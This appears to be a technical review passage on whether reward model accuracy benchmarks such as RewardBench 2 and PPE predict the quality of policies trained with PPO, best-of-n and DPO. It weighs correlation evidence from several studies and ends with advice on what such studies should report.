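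A smaller correlation is expected when the models are more alike. Suppose a straight line relates accuracy to policy performance, with the same scatter around it everywhere. If the correlation is $r$ over a wide range of accuracies, and a narrower group has only a fraction $u$ of that spread, the correlation within the group is

$$r' = \frac{u\,r}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + u^2 r^2}}$$

The scores of the nine strong models have only 31% of the spread of all 12, which should lower the correlation from 0.88 to about 0.50. The actual correlation is −0.26, which suggests that once a related reward model is reasonably good, further accuracy gains bring little benefit in this setup. The policies' averages also have a standard deviation of only 0.4 points, much of which could be random variation between training runs.

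For a developer choosing among serious candidates, the relevant comparison is the one among the nine strong models. A correlation that includes deliberately broken models overstates how well accuracy predicts performance in that setting. Frick and colleagues made their comparison harder by choosing popular models with high scores on the original *RewardBench*. Among these models, *RewardBench* scores correlated negatively with the human votes.

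Pooling models of different sizes can also create a misleading correlation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* found a weak positive relationship between accuracy and policy performance for IPO when model sizes were pooled. But larger models both predicted preferences better and wrote better summaries, and the paper found no clear relationship among models of the same size. The pooled result would therefore not have helped a developer whose model size was fixed.

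Chen and colleagues' finding that a moderately accurate reward model produced the best policy may come partly from how they compared models. They looked for the best-performing policy among many combinations of reward model and training length. If ten reward models were equally good and only chance separated their policies, the most accurate one would come first only 10% of the time. Their result is therefore weak evidence that moderate accuracy is better.

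One proposed explanation is that highly accurate reward models cause overfitting, but accuracy was measured on test data, where an overfitted reward model should do worse. The rewards don't support a single explanation either. The best-performing reward model gave more variable rewards than the most accurate one for relevance and completeness, but less variable rewards for factuality.

### Light and heavy optimisation

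Accuracy usually predicts best-of-$n$ results better than PPO results. Wen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.75 with best-of-$n$ and 0.61 with PPO. For the nine strong models that Malik and colleagues studied, the correlation is 0.71 with best-of-16 and −0.26 with PPO, although the best-of-16 correlation drops to 0.35 without the lowest-scoring model. Best-of-$n$ selects from outputs that the starting policy already produces, and if errors are independent and normally distributed, accuracy on those outputs determines the gain exactly. PPO can move the policy towards outputs that the test didn't cover.

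The six models of Ma and colleagues are an exception, because the correlation is slightly higher for PPO than for best-of-16. With only six policies, a small change in their order could reverse that difference.

PPO settings also affect how well accuracy forecasts policy performance. Wen and colleagues used no drift penalty, so overoptimisation could affect their results. Malik and colleagues used a penalty and reported the best checkpoint they found across several training settings. This would hide much of the harm from overoptimisation, and may help explain why reward models with scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced such similar policies.

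The most informative test comparisons also depend on the optimiser. Wen and colleagues ranked responses by true reward and built test sets from different parts of the ranking. Accuracy best predicted policy performance under best-of-$n$ when the test paired middling responses with poor ones, and under PPO when it paired very good responses with middling ones. Wen and colleagues suggest that PPO pushes the policy further, so the reward model must be accurate on responses better than those the starting policy usually produces.

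### Simulated and human judges

Wen and colleagues used the same function to label the test set and score the final policies, which favored accuracy as a predictor. The test had no careless labels, and its labels matched the goal the policies were scored on. With human labels and the same settings, developers would probably see a weaker correlation than the 0.61 found under PPO.

Chen and colleagues assessed their policies with three less reliable judges, reward models that were 69.6%, 77.8% and 70.9% accurate on relevance, factuality and completeness. The best reward models under test reached 69%, 77% and 70%. Since the judges were only about as accurate as these models, a policy could score badly because its reward model and the judge made different mistakes.

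Random variation in the votes had little effect on the correlation in the human study. Each policy's rating has a standard error of about 5 points, compared with a standard deviation of 17 between policies. Removing that error would raise the correlation only from 0.71 to about 0.73.

Voters' tendency to prefer longer answers is a bigger complication. Always choosing the longer answer predicts 59.8% of human votes in the PPE test, better than three of the nine reward models. On pairs where voters preferred the shorter answer, Nemotron-4-340B was the most accurate reward model, at 62.7%, yet its policy came last. InternLM2-7B was the least accurate on those pairs, at 45.8%, and its policy came third.

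The test labels and final ratings came from users of the same website, so accuracy may have predicted the ratings partly because both reflected those users' taste in style. When Frick and colleagues adjusted the ratings for style, accuracy on human votes became slightly less predictive, but accuracy on questions with verifiable answers predicted the ratings as well as before.

*PRMB* used BERTScore, which compares two texts using a language model's internal representations of their words. This is a narrow measure of counselling quality, because a good reply does not have to resemble the one a particular counsellor gave. The paper reports a correlation of 0.70 for its own test and 0.63 for RewardBench 2, but with nine reward models, this difference is not evidence that the specialised test predicts better.

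### Reward models built for another policy

The three reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had the highest RewardBench 2 scores of the 17 that Malik and colleagues used for PPO. They also gave the three best results in best-of-16 selection. But under PPO, the top scorer raised the policy's score only from 54.1 to 54.5. The gap remained when the researchers tried a weaker drift penalty.

This is surprising because Tulu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct both start from the same base model. In a separate test on 977 prompts, Malik and colleagues found that reward models slightly favour text from their own model family, but it isn't clear how that preference would cause such a large loss. Training prompts also matter, since two reward models built on Tulu 3 but trained only on other prompts also produced weaker policies than the nine related ones.

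The problem doesn't show up on other accuracy tests either. The three Llama-based models score 88.6 to 89.3 on the original *RewardBench*, while the nine related models score at most 85.9. This is consistent with Razin and colleagues' theorem that which of two reward models is better can depend on the starting policy.

Wen and colleagues could not have observed this effect, because they built every reward model on the same language model as the policy. In the human study, reward models from other families, such as InternLM2-7B, sometimes worked well. This may be because DPO used the reward model only to choose between responses the starting policy had already generated, which is closer to best-of-$n$ than to PPO.

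Building the test from the policy's own responses didn't clearly make accuracy a better predictor of policy performance. When Wen and colleagues tried it, the correlation rose from 0.61 to 0.65 for PPO but fell from 0.75 to 0.64 for best-of-$n$.

The robot study had a further mismatch, because Thiruvenkadam and colleagues tested their reward models on 250 recorded attempts by two policies, neither of which was the one they later trained. They concluded that such measures "only loosely predict RL success". In a cup-stacking task, the original reward model estimated that the task was about half done before any cup had moved. Training with it cut the success rate from 45% to 5%. A measure that only ranks attempts at the same task can't detect an error that adds the same amount to every score.

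All four versions retrained with examples of failure had higher average success rates over three tasks, between 60% and 73%, than the original's 40%. Each average comes from 60 trials, so the differences among the four could be due to chance.

### The practical case for accuracy

Developers usually want to pick one good reward model, not rank them all. The next table uses published results from Malik et al. and Frick et al. to show what would have happened if developers had picked the model with the highest accuracy.

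| Candidates and optimiser | Result for the most accurate | Average result | Best result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 17 reward models, best-of-16 | 56.4 | 49.6 | 56.4 |
| 17 reward models, PPO | 54.5 | 57.1 | 60.7 |
| 12 related reward models, PPO | 59.8 | 57.4 | 60.7 |
| Nine strong, related reward models, PPO | 59.8 | 60.1 | 60.7 |
| Nine well-known reward models, DPO, human rating | 1,216 | 1,190 | 1,216 |

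Choosing the reward model with the highest accuracy gives the best candidate for best-of-16 and in the human study. It also works fairly well for PPO if all the candidates are related to the policy, because it rules out the weak ones. Among nine strong, related candidates, it is no better than choosing at random, but the loss is under a point. The serious mistake is to choose the most accurate model regardless of what it was built on.

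In a similar test, Wen and colleagues gave the most accurate of nine reward models a score of 1 if it produced the best policy, 1/2 for the second best, 1/3 for the third best, and so on. The score averaged 0.63 for best-of-$n$ and 0.52 for PPO, while choosing a model at random would average 0.31.

Accuracy is most useful for screening out bad reward models. In Malik and colleagues' PPO experiment, all three weak models produced worse policies than any of the nine strong ones, and the worst left the policy 16 points below where it had started. Testing an 8-billion-parameter reward model on RewardBench 2 takes about eight minutes, so developers can rule out such models quickly.

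Large gains in accuracy may also predict better policy performance when small ones do not. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduced a reward model that predicted preferences on science and technical tasks with 81.0% accuracy, compared with 54.8% for earlier models. Training with the paper's reward models raised Llama 3.1 8B's average score across 20 benchmarks from 47.4% to 56.3%. But these reward models compare each output with a reference answer, which gives them information that most reward models lack, so higher accuracy may not be the only reason for the gain.

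Accuracy has also forecast policy performance better than several other measures that take little compute. Frick and colleagues tested whether each reward model's scores ranked 20 language models in the same order as human votes did. How closely the rankings matched had almost no correlation with the ratings of the trained policies. Of the nine reward models, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B matched the human ranking best, with a rank correlation of 0.95, but it had the lowest accuracy on individual votes, and its policy finished near the bottom. A reward model can get the average quality of each language model right while making many mistakes on individual answers, and training depends on individual answers.

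Calibration error correlated only weakly with policy performance in Wen and colleagues' experiment (0.17 for best-of-$n$ and 0.06 for PPO). Other measures look more promising but require more work. Reward variance and Shang and colleagues' harm-aware accuracy both require samples from the policy, and Lai and colleagues' fidelity score requires a strong language model to check the reward model's reasons.

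### What to report alongside accuracy

Anyone who publishes an accuracy figure should also report the reward model's base model and the source of its training prompts, since both affected PPO results. For PPO, Malik and colleagues advise developers to take the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model and use it to train a new one from their policy's model family, rather than use the published model.

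Accuracy in each domain is more useful than a single average. Frick and colleagues put the scores for different kinds of prompt on a common scale and compared several ways of combining them. Giving most weight to a reward model's weakest domains produced the highest correlation with human ratings, 0.80. They suggest that a policy can exploit a weakness in any domain during training. The size of the improvement is uncertain because there were only nine reward models and many combinations to choose from.

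Accuracy also predicts performance better when the test matches the intended use, at least for best-of-$n$. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, accuracy on mathematics correlated at 0.61 with best-of-$n$ results in mathematics, compared with 0.24 to 0.34 for accuracy in other categories. Under PPO, the correlation between accuracy and results in mathematics was only 0.15. The researchers suggest that different kinds of prompt affect one another during PPO training. Replacing or rewording the test prompts also made accuracy a weaker predictor of PPO results.

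Increasing the number of responses per prompt in the test set from two to five raised the correlation with policy performance from 0.64 to 0.66 for best-of-$n$ and from 0.64 to 0.67 for PPO. A measure that used the whole ranking of the five responses reached 0.68 and 0.69. These gains are small, but adding responses to existing prompts generally helped more than adding the same number of responses through new prompts. When the number of human comparisons is fixed, this advantage is smaller for best-of-$n$ and disappears for PPO.

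The accuracy figures would be easier to interpret beside a simple baseline, such as always choosing the longer answer. An accuracy of 59% on human votes is above chance, but this rule gets almost 60%. It gets only 46% on PPE's questions with verifiable answers, so reporting both results helps show whether a reward model has learned more than a preference for length.

For tasks with checkable answers, developers can also plot the quality of the response that the reward model selects from $n$ samples as $n$ grows. Frick and colleagues recommend reporting the highest point on this curve and the value at $n = 32$. If the second value is lower, sampling more responses has started to reduce quality. Neither measure predicted the human ratings as well as accuracy did, but Frick and colleagues expect both to matter more for algorithms with a greater risk of overoptimisation than DPO.

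These checks can reduce a long list of reward models to a few candidates. Because accuracy barely distinguishes strong reward models under PPO, choosing among them requires short training runs with the actual policy, judged by something other than the reward model. Repeating each run would show whether a difference of half a point is real.

Future correlation studies could also be more informative if they tested more reward models. Detecting a true correlation of 0.5 four times out of five takes about 29 independent reward models, and only the best-of-16 study had that many. Studies should also report the correlation among strong reward models separately, and how much policy performance developers would lose by choosing the most accurate reward model instead of the one that yields the best policy.
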